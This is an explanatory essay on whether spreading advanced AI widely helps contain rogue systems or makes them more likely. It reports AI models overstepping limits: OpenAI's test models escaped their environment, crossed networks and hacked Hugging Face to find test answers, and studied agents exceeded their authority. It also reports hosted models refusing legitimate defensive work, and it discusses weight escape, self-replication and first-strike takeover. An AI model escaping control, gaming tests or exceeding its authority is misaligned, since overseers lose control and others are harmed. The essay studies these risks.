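# Spreading Advanced AI Across Many Actors: A Check on Misaligned Systems or Fuel for Rogue AI

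## What it means to spread advanced AI widely, and what could go wrong

Diffusion is the spread of advanced AI to many actors through models that anyone can download, many competing developers, or broad paid access. People who work on AI safety have disagreed since at least 2015 about whether diffusion makes a dangerous AI system easier or harder to stop. Some think the best protection against a system with bad goals is many other systems, run by different people, that can detect and oppose it. Others think wide release is irreversible and gives such a system more places to start and more copies to run.

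In July 2026, Hugging Face, an American company that hosts a large public collection of AI models and datasets, discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its internal systems, stolen credentials and moved through several computing clusters over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests, because a log full of attack commands looks much the same whether an attacker or an investigator submits it. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.AI had published for anyone to download. They ran it on their own servers and finished the work in hours instead of the usual days. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a combination of its own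 models. The company had been testing their hacking ability internally, with their usual refusals reduced, and the models had broken out of the test environment to look for the answers to the test.

In this case, the defenders facing a misbehaving model had a capable model of their own, GLM-5.2. Without one, they would have had to work through the log by hand, because hosted models refused the task. But nobody can withdraw GLM-5.2 now, and attackers can download it as easily as defenders can. When Hugging Face wrote its disclosure, it did not yet know whether a hosted or an open model had powered the attack.

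### Weights, and what their holder can do

Once training ends, a language model is essentially a very large file of numbers. These numbers, called weights, are the parameters that define how the model behaves (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, and much of the argument about release follows from that.

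An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model is one that people can reach only through its developer's service, which can monitor use and withdraw access. (The press often calls open-weight models "open source". Most are not. As Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out, the release usually leaves out the training data and the training process, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it.)

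Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further, usually on a fairly small set of new examples. Fine-tuning can add a skill, such as fluency in a language that the developer neglected. It can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards by accident, and standard tests often missed the damage. A developer's safety tests therefore describe the model as released, and the versions people are running a month later may behave differently.

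Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A rival does not need the original model's weights, only a large number of its answers, which can be bought through an ordinary account. Open models can therefore gain some of a closed model's ability. How much current open-weight models owe to distillation is disputed. Artzi writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if the claims of distillation are true, the open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes making the practice legitimate by having the leading closed laboratories sell distillation rights to American open-weight developers.

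A developer that hosts its own model can watch for abuse, limit the rate of requests, cut off a customer, repair a safeguard or retire the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer has none of them over a downloaded copy. Hosting sites can delete a published model, and Bengio and colleagues think that this deters many casual misusers, but anyone who already has the file can keep it or post it elsewhere. A developer that keeps its model closed can still release it at any time, but it cannot undo a release.

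### Three kinds of diffusion

People who argue about spreading AI often mean different things by it: publishing weights, having several rival companies with closed models, or selling everyone access to a closed model. These arrangements differ in who can see what the AI is doing, who can stop it, and how many operators can act without one another's permission.

| Kind of diffusion | Who can monitor use | Who can switch it off | Independent operators |
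|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Whoever runs each copy | Each operator, for its own copies; nobody, for all of them | Anyone with enough hardware |
| Several developers with closed models | Each developer, for its own service | Each developer, or a government with power over it | One per developer |
| Broad paid access to one closed model | The provider | The provider, or a government with power over it | One, however many customers it has |

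The bottom row is the easiest to mistake for wide distribution, because even a service with a hundred million customers depends on one company's weights, filters and off-switch. In June 2026 the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, as The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reports. The power to withdraw a model will reassure people who fear a rogue system, but anyone who means to rely on AI for defence has to plan for losing access. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of release decisions, lists sudden withdrawal among the risks of controlled access, along with surveillance, discriminatory denial and political capture. The blocked requests at Hugging Face were a mild case of the same dependence. Providers can also relax restrictions for selected users. After the attack, OpenAI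 admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders wider use of its models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that paid access with light monitoring could deliver most of what people want from wide availability without the proliferation.

Having several competing developers rather than one meaningfully increases the number of operators. Each company has its own staff and training runs and can shut down its own model, so a bad decision at one need not disable the others. The number of operators is still small, and the public holds none of the weights. Shutting down all the models requires every company to agree or a government to compel them.

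When a developer publishes a model's weights, people it has never heard of can run the model. Krywko (2026) recounts in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. A week after that, it published the weights, which let other organisations run the model themselves. But Kimi K3 is far too large for a personal computer, since its 2.8 trillion parameters fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger of malicious use of the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Smaller models, however, do run on personal devices. Many users of open weights rent them from a cloud company, which can monitor its customers and cut them off even though the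 original developer cannot.

Diffusion can increase the number of AI owners without increasing the number of distinct models. If a thousand companies each run Kimi K3, they operate independently, but any flaw in the model's weights is present in all thousand copies. Several rival developers may give the world only a handful of owners, but each would have a separately trained model. A world in which several AI systems or their owners hold comparable power is called multipolar, and whether it has many owners, many distinct systems, or both matters to the argument.

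### How an AI system could come to act without control

Misuse is harm done by a person who directs an AI system, such as a criminal who has a model write ransomware. Misalignment is a system's pursuit of goals that its developers and users did not intend. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed in place.

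Much of what people write about open weights concerns misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for instance, treats open-weight models as a misuse problem and covers loss of control under a separate heading. Evidence about misuse does not automatically apply to loss of control, or vice versa. Safeguards that block criminals' requests do little about a model that has developed a harmful goal of its own, and criminals can still use a well-behaved model once someone has fine-tuned that behavior away.

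A rogue AI is a system acting outside the control of any person or organisation, whether it escaped or somebody let it loose. Most misaligned systems are not rogue. For example, a model that cheats on a test inside a company is misaligned, but the company can turn it off. The literature also uses a wider term, loss of control, which *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies whenever developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The paper also describes a passive version, in which people delegate important decisions to AI until oversight stops being practical. That could happen without any system going rogue.

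A system could escape from its developer. OpenAI's models had no direct internet access during their test, but they found an unknown flaw in the software through which they could install packages, then worked their way across OpenAI's research network to a machine that was online. The escape was limited because OpenAI still controlled the machines, and it later deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved. OpenAI's account mentions no copying of weights. In a fuller escape, a model would copy its weights to computers that the developer does not control, then obtain computing power and run further copies of itself without human help, which is called autonomous replication. Thieves could also steal the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they warn that stolen weights would bring the risks of an open release, possibly without any of the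 precautions.

Careless operation can lead to loss of control even when an AI system has no plan and does not escape. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports experiments on AI agents doing legitimate work. The researchers varied the pressure the task put on the agent, whether the limits on its authority were intact or degraded, and whether an unsafe action was available. Loss of control rose from 0% to 55% when the limits were degraded and an unsafe action was available, while pressure made it only somewhat worse. The researchers then tested this combination under high pressure in ten new kinds of ordinary work. Agents exceeded their authority in 62% of 250 runs, although every task had a permitted solution and no malicious user was involved.

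Real incidents look similar. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 incident reports from January 2025 to September 2026 and found that in 20 of them the agent's environment had let an out-of-bounds action take effect. This proportion probably overstates the support for the theory, because an agent that tries something forbidden and fails is less likely to appear in an incident report. Still, it suggests that whether such actions take effect depends a good deal on how carefully each operator sets the boundaries, and diffusion changes who the operators are.

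Finally, a person could release a system on purpose. Bengio and colleagues mention two possible motives, malice and the belief that less human control over AI would be good, which some people may come to hold because they are attached to the systems they talk to. They are unsure how common such people are and whether they could succeed. Such a person can remove the safeguards from a model with published weights and give it a goal and a computer, but would have to steal a closed model first or find a way to misuse the service while the provider monitors it.

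People disagree about whether open weights have so far made any of this worse. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release aggravates it compared with closed release. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. One of the two organisations behind the framework is Z.AI, which publishes GLM. A lack of past cases also offers little reassurance about models more capable than any yet released. But the July attack, the most prominent breakout on record, came from a closed developer.

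### Where things stand in December 2026

American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, make the best closed models, and Chinese laboratories make most of the best open-weight ones. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models, which were some months behind, on the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The other leading Chinese open-weight developers are Z.AI (GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen). Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the preceding year, according to Hugging Face data cited in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Recent exceptions to the Chinese lead include Amazon's Ergo, whose weights were published on 1 December, and three models on Amazon's list of open-weight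 rivals (Amazon, 2026): Large 4 from the French company Mistral, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. All these comparisons cover publicly available models, but developers also keep stronger ones to themselves, as the July attack showed.

### What the answer depends on

When one model goes wrong, the others are still sound if failures are independent, meaning that one model's failure makes another's no more likely. In a common-cause failure, a single cause such as shared training data makes several models fail together, so the defenders would fail along with the model they were meant to stop. Even sound defenders have to be willing to act, so it also matters whether misaligned systems would oppose one another or collude, meaning cooperate against the interests of the people they work for.

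Other questions concern what a rogue system could do and how fast anyone could respond. Can a downloaded model pay for its own computing power and keep itself running without human help? How much does an attacker gain from the technology compared with a defender who also has it (the offence-defence balance)? The answer depends partly on the capability lag, the time between a capability appearing in the best closed models and in the best open-weight ones, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) regards as time for defenders to prepare. Once the weights are public, can anyone still influence who runs them, and for what?

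## The case that many AI systems can hold a rogue one in check

Elon Musk and Sam Altman launched OpenAI in December 2015 partly to keep powerful AI from ending up with a single owner. The journalist Steven Levy interviewed them about the launch, and *Should AI Be Open?*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2015), quotes their exchange on safety to argue against it. Musk said that some people wanted many AIs and others wanted a small number, and added, "We think probably many is good." Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering a "Dr. Evil" who used its work. Altman replied that most humans are good and can jointly contain the bad ones, and that "many, many AIs" would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He worried about a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

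Altman's answer proposes the same remedy for misuse and misalignment. Long experience supports the claim that good people outnumber bad ones, but the same claim about powerful AI systems was a guess, since nobody had built any. Many AIs also look attractive beside one all-powerful AI, but Altman did not compare them with a handful of closely watched ones.

OpenAI's founders made safety a condition of spreading AI widely, writing that it should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" (MIT Technology Review, *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, 2015). OpenAI later stopped publishing the weights of its best models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, told The Verge in March 2023 that the early commitment to openness had been a mistake, because it makes no sense to give away an extremely powerful AI.

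### LeCun, Zuckerberg and the police analogy

The argument's best-known advocate in 2023 and 2024 was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. In debates and interviews, he argued that good AI would defeat bad AI. He holds that intelligence does not bring an urge to dominate, so engineers who give a system sensible objectives and limits will usually get one that keeps to them. He expects exceptions, through bad design or bad intent. But he argues that people with good intentions are more numerous and better funded, so they will have smarter AIs and will use them to take down the bad ones, much as police and armies deal with human threats.

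The police analogy supports the argument less than it first seems to. Police usually prevail because the state has more people, money and information than criminals do, not because each officer is a match for each criminal. If everyone downloads the same model, that alone doesn't give defenders this advantage, so it has to come from somewhere else.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that if AI is widely deployed, "larger actors can check the power of smaller bad actors". If everyone has models of about the same generation, whoever can run more copies for longer gets more out of them, and governments and large companies have far more computing power than criminals do. As an example, Zuckerberg cited Meta's social networks, where the company's large systems catch fraudsters who use smaller ones.

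Relying on many AI systems for defence works well against a criminal, and probably against a rogue AI that has escaped onto a few stolen machines. It works badly against a system that goes wrong inside a company with some of the world's largest data centres, because that system may start out with more computing power than the people trying to stop it. OpenAI's models were inside such a company when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

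### Buterin and building the defences first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, is more doubtful about a balance among AIs and more hopeful about defence. In the November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Buterin proposed "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential and "acc" stands for acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that make attack harder, such as better air filtering, software proved free of whole classes of bugs, and tools that help people judge what they read. Releasing AI models openly helps if it gets these technologies built.

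In the same essay, Buterin considered having many developers build many AIs so that none grows far stronger than the others, but worried that such a balance would be unstable. Ethereum's developers have tried for years to keep any single piece of software from running more than half of the network, partly so that one bug cannot bring the network down. This takes constant effort because users tend to move to whatever is most popular. If variety is that hard to maintain among programs whose users openly want it, it may not arise by itself among AI systems. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin also discussed an emergency measure. If milder measures looked insufficient, governments could be given the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two.

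Buterin addressed rogue AI most directly in July 2025, in a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues had published in April. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons around 2030. Buterin objected that the leading AI in the story gains extraordinary powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. A civilisation whose medicine advances as fast as it does in the scenario should also be able to detect a new pathogen in the air, filter it out and produce treatments quickly. Similarly, if a very persuasive AI is trying to manipulate someone, that person could have their own AI adviser. But the adviser is useful only if the manipulator doesn't control it, which is a reason to want capable models that people can run themselves.

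Buterin did not conclude that all would be well, and he still thought slower AI progress would be safer. But while Altman and LeCun rely on good AIs to fight a bad one when it appears, Buterin wants people to use AI beforehand to make the world hard for a bad one to attack. His approach depends less on good AIs winning a fight, but it requires people to do that work in time.

### The open letter of July 2026

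In the summer of 2026 the argument became part of a lobbying campaign. *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that officials in Washington were debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models like Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled on 16 July. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an American model. Twenty-five organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July. They included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

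The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding the letter and reads it as an attempt to head off any government move to ban or limit open weights on safety grounds. Willison counted 235 signers by 2 August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign and published its own reply. Axios also observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips on which every additional model runs. The signers may still be right, but their signatures can't be counted as 235 independent judgements about safety.

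Most of the letter concerns access, competition and customers' control over their own data. Its safety case takes up two paragraphs and makes two claims. One is that when attackers use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to their attacks. The signers have human attackers in mind, but the claim also applies to rogue AI, since it makes little immediate difference to a defender watching a break-in whether a person or a runaway agent is typing the commands.

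Defenders could have comparable capability without open weights if a company gave them access to a closed model. The argument for open weights is that such access can fail when defenders need it, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on it. Nvidia made this argument three days after the letter, when it launched an alliance of companies for open AI security. In a post that Axios quotes, it wrote that defenders who cannot run and adapt AI on their own infrastructure are constrained "at exactly the moment speed matters most".

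The other claim is that a few closed models amount to "a small number of single points of failure". In engineering, a single point of failure is a part whose breakdown stops the whole system. A closed AI service could become one if its provider went offline or withdrew access, leaving everyone who depends on it without help. The model itself might also go wrong without anyone outside noticing, which the signers allude to when they write that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

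Publishing weights helps with the first of these, because a downloaded copy keeps working whatever its developer does. It helps with the second only if outsiders find the faults and people don't all use the same model. The signers acknowledge that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions "are difficult to trace or reverse", but they still think restriction is the wrong response.

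### Zuckerberg's balance of power, and what Meta has released

Zuckerberg went further than the letter, publishing an op-ed on 28 July, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026), and an essay of some 6,500 words on 10 August, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Chan and Ortutay (2026) note in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that a Meta model had hacked another company days before the essay appeared. Zuckerberg told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralisation worried him more than "any of the specific risks others are talking about".

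The long essay is the fullest statement of the argument by anyone who runs a leading AI company. Zuckerberg starts with people, arguing that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases without deserving to, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He also argues that if only one person had a superintelligent hacker, no system would be safe, but if everyone had one, they would use it to find and repair their own weaknesses. The lawyer example is easier to accept because a court has a judge and rules that bind both sides. A cyberattack has no judge, and the attacker may need only one unrepaired weakness.

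Zuckerberg then applies the same reasoning to AI itself. He rejects the hope of a single benevolent superintelligence because, he argues, people's values conflict and no one system could serve them all. He wants as many people and businesses as possible to run agents with different goals, so that the agents check one another as competitors do in a market. He writes that having "multiple frontier labs whose models have different values" would also help. On this view, the most dangerous course is for a leading lab to train powerful models and keep them for itself, because no other system could then check them.

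Zuckerberg does not think equal access is enough by itself. He expects police forces and armies to have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes more advanced models. He also wants laboratories to give defenders a head start by sharing partly trained versions of new models with the government, so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets the finished product.

The second passage concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and uses each improved version to make the next. Zuckerberg accepts that such a system, running on a fraction of the world's computers, "could theoretically" become so efficient that it commanded more intelligence than everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies build enough computing capacity to stay in that race and devote a large majority of it to goals that people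 set. The journalist Alex Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, calls this "less a plan to stop the race than a proposal to outbuild it". The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the danger it is meant to address, because a large majority of the world's computers might not provide a majority of its intelligence if one system could become a hundred times more efficient.

Meta has not consistently followed this argument in its own releases. It published the weights of its Llama models and built much of its reputation in AI on them. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that, as superintelligence approached, the company would need to be careful about what it open-sourced. Competition may also have been a reason for caution. Fortune (2025) pointed out that publishing a powerful model lets rivals copy it, although Zuckerberg had said the year before that Meta's business did not rely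 on selling access to models. In April 2026 Meta kept the first model of its new Muse Spark line closed, as Quartz (2026) reported.

Meta resumed releases with the August essay, starting with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough for a single consumer graphics card. On 12 October it introduced its most capable family, Muse Wonder, which customers can reach only through Meta's own services (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Fried's *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Meta would not say whether it would ever open those weights. Three days later Meta published the weights of a model from an older line, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters and runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta gave it extra safety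 training because its weights would be public, and limited its commercial use in the licence.

Meta sells access to its best models and gives away the next tier down. Anyone can pay to use Muse Wonder, so Meta isn't keeping it to itself in the sense Zuckerberg warned about. But if Muse Wonder went rogue, outsiders who wanted to oppose it with models they controlled would have to use weaker ones.

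### The philosophical version: "The Polarity Problem"

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein made the argument more carefully in a 2023 draft, *The Polarity Problem*. They ask whether the future will belong to a single superintelligent AI (a unipolar outcome) or to several (a multipolar one), and which would be better for humanity. They consider the hard case, in which LeCun is wrong about the urge to dominate, by assuming that the systems plan ahead, seek power and can improve themselves.

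Suppose each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning it shares humanity's values. In a unipolar world, the outcome depends on one system, and humanity has a 90% chance of losing. In a multipolar world with many systems, about a tenth will be aligned, so people will have powerful advocates, even if each is only one among many. The two philosophers add that humans might keep some influence even where most systems are not aligned, as small states do by joining coalitions.

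If each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one of ten is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With fifty systems, it is above 99%. But these figures hold only if each system's chance of being aligned is independent of the others. If the systems are either all aligned or all misaligned, the chance stays at 10% even with fifty of them.

Altman expected the good AIs to outnumber the bad, but here the aligned systems are outnumbered nine to one, and the argument depends on what a minority can obtain by bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that several superintelligences might fight long wars, with humanity as a "civilian casualty". If such conflict were likely enough, gambling on a single AI could be safer. Their preference for a multipolar world is explicitly tentative.

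The rest of the draft asks which outcome to expect, and the answer is less comfortable for people who favour diffusion. The first powerful system has a motive to disable its rivals before they can stop it. Let *AT* be the time it needs to prepare an attack, *DT* the time the second system needs to prepare a defence, and *LT* the lag between the two systems' starts. Both also need some time *TT* to become capable of either. Counting from the first system's start, its attack comes at *TT* + *AT*, and the second system's defence is ready at *LT* + *TT* + *DT*. *TT* appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves a unipolar outcome whenever

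*AT* < *LT* + *DT*.

If a rival is 15 days behind the leader and needs 3 days to prepare a defence, it survives only if the leader's attack takes more than 18 days to prepare. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate the probability of a unipolar outcome using illustrative averages for these three times, with modest uncertainty around each. The probability is about 0.3% when the average lag is 15 days, the defence time 3 days and the attack time 30 days. It rises to nearly 100% when the lag is 60 days and the attack time 6 days, with the same defence time.

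The more groups are building advanced systems, the shorter the lag is likely to be between the first system and the second. But either of two conditions is enough to produce a unipolar outcome: a lag longer than the attack time, or a defence time longer than the attack time. Shortening the lag does nothing about the second condition. Even if two systems started on the same day, the attacker would win if attacks were quicker to prepare than defences. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a provisional case that both conditions are fairly likely, so they think the safer outcome is the less probable one unless people act to change the odds. That would take both spreading AI and work on defence of the kind Buterin describes.

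In this simple model, a successful attack permanently disempowers its target, the first system strikes as soon as it can, and humans do not switch anything off. A real contest would probably be messier, with partial successes and time to recover. The model is still useful because it separates how strong the systems are from how quickly they can act, a distinction that the term "balance of power" obscures.

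### The argument as five premises

Nobody in this history sets the argument out in full. Combining their versions gives something like this:

1. **Comparable strength.** When a system goes rogue, people who want to stop it control other systems of about the same ability.
2. **Mostly sound systems.** Most of those other systems do what their operators intend.
3. **Defence keeps pace.** Defenders gain at least as much from the technology as attackers do.
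4. **No decisive winner.** No single system can beat all the others together, whether by striking first or by improving itself faster than they can respond.
5. **Failures that do not coincide.** Whatever made the rogue system go wrong has not made most of the others go wrong as well.

If all five premises hold, the other systems can probably contain a rogue one. The premises overlap less than they seem to. Systems can be equally strong on Monday and very unequal by Friday, so the first does not guarantee the fourth. The second and fifth are also distinct. If systems are sound 90% of the time, one in ten may be faulty at any moment, leaving nine to deal with it, or all ten may be sound on most days and then fail on the same day.

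| | Comparable strength | Mostly sound | Defence keeps pace | No decisive winner | Failures do not coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk and Altman | Assumed | Stated, by analogy with people | Assumed | Stated as the aim | Assumed |
| LeCun | Stated: good AIs will be stronger | Stated | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Buterin | Stated as a need | Assumed | Argued, if people build defences | Doubted | Raised through Ethereum's software |
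| The July 2026 letter | Stated as a need | Assumed | Implied | Assumed | Partly, in "single points of failure" |
| Zuckerberg | Stated | Stated, as a result of mass adoption | Stated for software, hedged for biology | Stated as a condition, with a warning | Mentioned as an extra benefit |
| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein | Treated as a question of lag | Not required | Doubted | Doubted | Assumed |

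Apart from LeCun's general confidence in engineering, only Zuckerberg offers an argument for the second premise. He reasons that people will not trust an agent with their lives unless it serves them, so once billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". But wide adoption shows only that an agent has behaved well in the situations its users have put it in. The agent that learned to go to a fixed spot instead of to the coin would have satisfied every user until somebody moved the coin. The newsletter Platformer complained more broadly that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds power over AI when the pressing question is whether anyone can control it. That complaint applies to the second premise because an agent that its owner cannot control does not help the owner hold a rogue system in check.

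The fifth premise gets the least support. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein need it for their law-of-large-numbers step but do not defend it. Zuckerberg would like laboratories to train models with different values, but he presents this as an improvement to a balance that already works. Buterin comes closest to treating variety as something people must deliberately maintain, but he was discussing blockchain software.

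The five premises are also not enough to justify publishing weights. A dozen rival companies with closed models could satisfy all of them, while one excellent open-weight model that everybody downloads would satisfy the first and might undermine the fifth. The case for releasing weights needs the further claim that, without them, too few people would have strong models they could count on in an emergency. The letter's signers make that claim, and the refusals at Hugging Face are some evidence for it. That evidence is weaker if closed providers can fix the problem by approving trusted defenders in advance.

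### The exception for biology

Zuckerberg himself makes an exception to the third premise. In the July op-ed he offered broad access as the answer to cyberattacks, but for biological threats he wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate on responsible deployment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argues that if the most dangerous use needs such an exception, the strategy can't be very reliable for more immediate risks such as cyberattacks either.

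Wroe's word "exempted" is a little strong for what Zuckerberg wrote in the longer Meta essay two weeks after the op-ed. He asks for "additional humility" about biology because history offers few precedents. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have seldom done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He wants laboratories to keep reducing the risk in their models, and governments to control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster. He would change the strategy if harmful cases began to appear. He still claims that giving people scientific capabilities should reduce the risks of harm in the long run, but he hedges this more than the matching claim about software and relies on other protections in the meantime.

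Wroe's inference from biology to cyberattacks is not very strong, because defence works differently in the two. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day at almost no cost. Defenders against a biological attack have to design, test, manufacture and administer a vaccine, and the attacker needs to do none of that. Wide access could easily favour defenders in cybersecurity and attackers in biology.

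However, the concession is more damaging in the case of rogue AI than Wroe suggests. Most criminals stick to one kind of skill, but a highly capable AI trying to disable its opponents could choose among methods, and it would have strong reason to choose the one they were least able to defend against. Excellent protection against hacking would then be worth much less if protection against engineered disease were poor. The third premise therefore has to hold in every domain where an attack could be catastrophic, but Zuckerberg is confident about only one of the two he discusses in detail.

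He has a reasonable reply, which is that an AI cannot make a pathogen out of text, so controls on materials and laboratories would obstruct a rogue system as well as a terrorist, and faster medicine would help against both. Buterin's filters and detectors are defences of the same kind. But these protections work only if people put them in place before the attack, and some, such as controls on materials, depend little on how many people have a powerful AI. Waiting for harmful examples before changing course also assumes that the first one will be small enough to learn from.

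## The case that wide release makes rogue AI more likely and harder to stop

Waiting for a first harmful case makes sense only if people can still change course afterwards. Opponents of wide release think that publishing a powerful model's weights takes that option away. Their argument, put together from about a decade of writing, goes like this:

1. **More operators, more chances.** Every additional person or organisation that can run a powerful model unsupervised adds a chance that one of them is careless or malicious.
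2. **No recall.** Nobody can withdraw published weights, so a mistaken release stays in the world.
3. **Removable safeguards.** Anyone who has the weights can train away the behaviour that made the model seem safe to publish.
4. **One may be enough.** A single capable system outside anyone's control could do catastrophic damage before others stop it.
5. **Competition punishes caution.** Developers who slow down to make a system safe lose ground to those who don't.

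Altman and LeCun reasoned that because most people mean well, most AIs will be on the right side. The argument above is about the worst or unluckiest people. Both can be right about human nature, since a population can be 99.9% decent and still contain thousands of people whom nobody should trust with a dangerous machine. They disagree on the fourth premise, which concerns whether other systems can reliably contain a rogue one. If they can, a few careless operators are a nuisance, much as computer viruses are today, but if they can't, it doesn't help that most people mean well.

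### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander thought in 2015 that Altman and Levy were wrong to focus on a Dr. Evil who uses a superintelligent AI, because he doubted that anyone could control one. He was more concerned about a race between Dr. Good, who would test an AI until confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who only wanted to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral would win if the two were otherwise evenly matched. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and provide an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download the work and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing, so "the most careless person in the world" determines how soon the AI is run.

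Alexander assumed that AI might be hard to control and might go through a "hard takeoff", a jump from animal-level to superhuman ability within a month or so. He granted that OpenAI's plan made more sense if progress was slow and control was easy, because many people would then have AIs of about equal strength. A hard takeoff would leave no period in which that was true.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist campaigning for openness about AI, replied in March 2016 with *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016). He pointed to the scale of computing that the first human-level AI would require. He saw large, secret projects as the ones to fear and wanted public opinion to turn against them.

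Alexander has since changed his view of the role of computing power. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in August 2026, he writes that he and other early critics "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". They pictured AI as a set of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone with a copy to become a leading laboratory. In fact, people who download a model can use it but can't build its successor without enormous computing power. Dr. Amoral therefore loses his short cut to superintelligence, but he can still run the model he has without safeguards or oversight.

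Alexander now calls himself neutral on open weights. He expects the best closed models to stay about six months ahead, so if their developers learn to align them, people can use those models to anticipate what open models will soon be able to do. That depends heavily on solving alignment, which he says nobody yet knows how to do. He expects governments to do little about criminal use until something goes wrong, then to act forcefully. He argues that AI will make a bioterrorist twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times as effective, and that a small attack would be enough to prompt a ban. He concedes that attempts are rare and progress is fast, so there may be no small attack before AI makes much larger ones possible.

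Even a timely ban would stop only future releases, so the plan works only if no model already published when the warning comes could cause the larger disaster. Alexander doesn't apply the plan to a takeover by a superintelligent AI, because he expects such a system to hide its intentions until it is ready to win.

### Bostrom on losing the option to pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work on superintelligence informed Alexander's essay, gave the subject its first long academic treatment in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). The paper mainly covers source code, algorithms and research ideas, since few people then thought of trained weights as the thing to guard.

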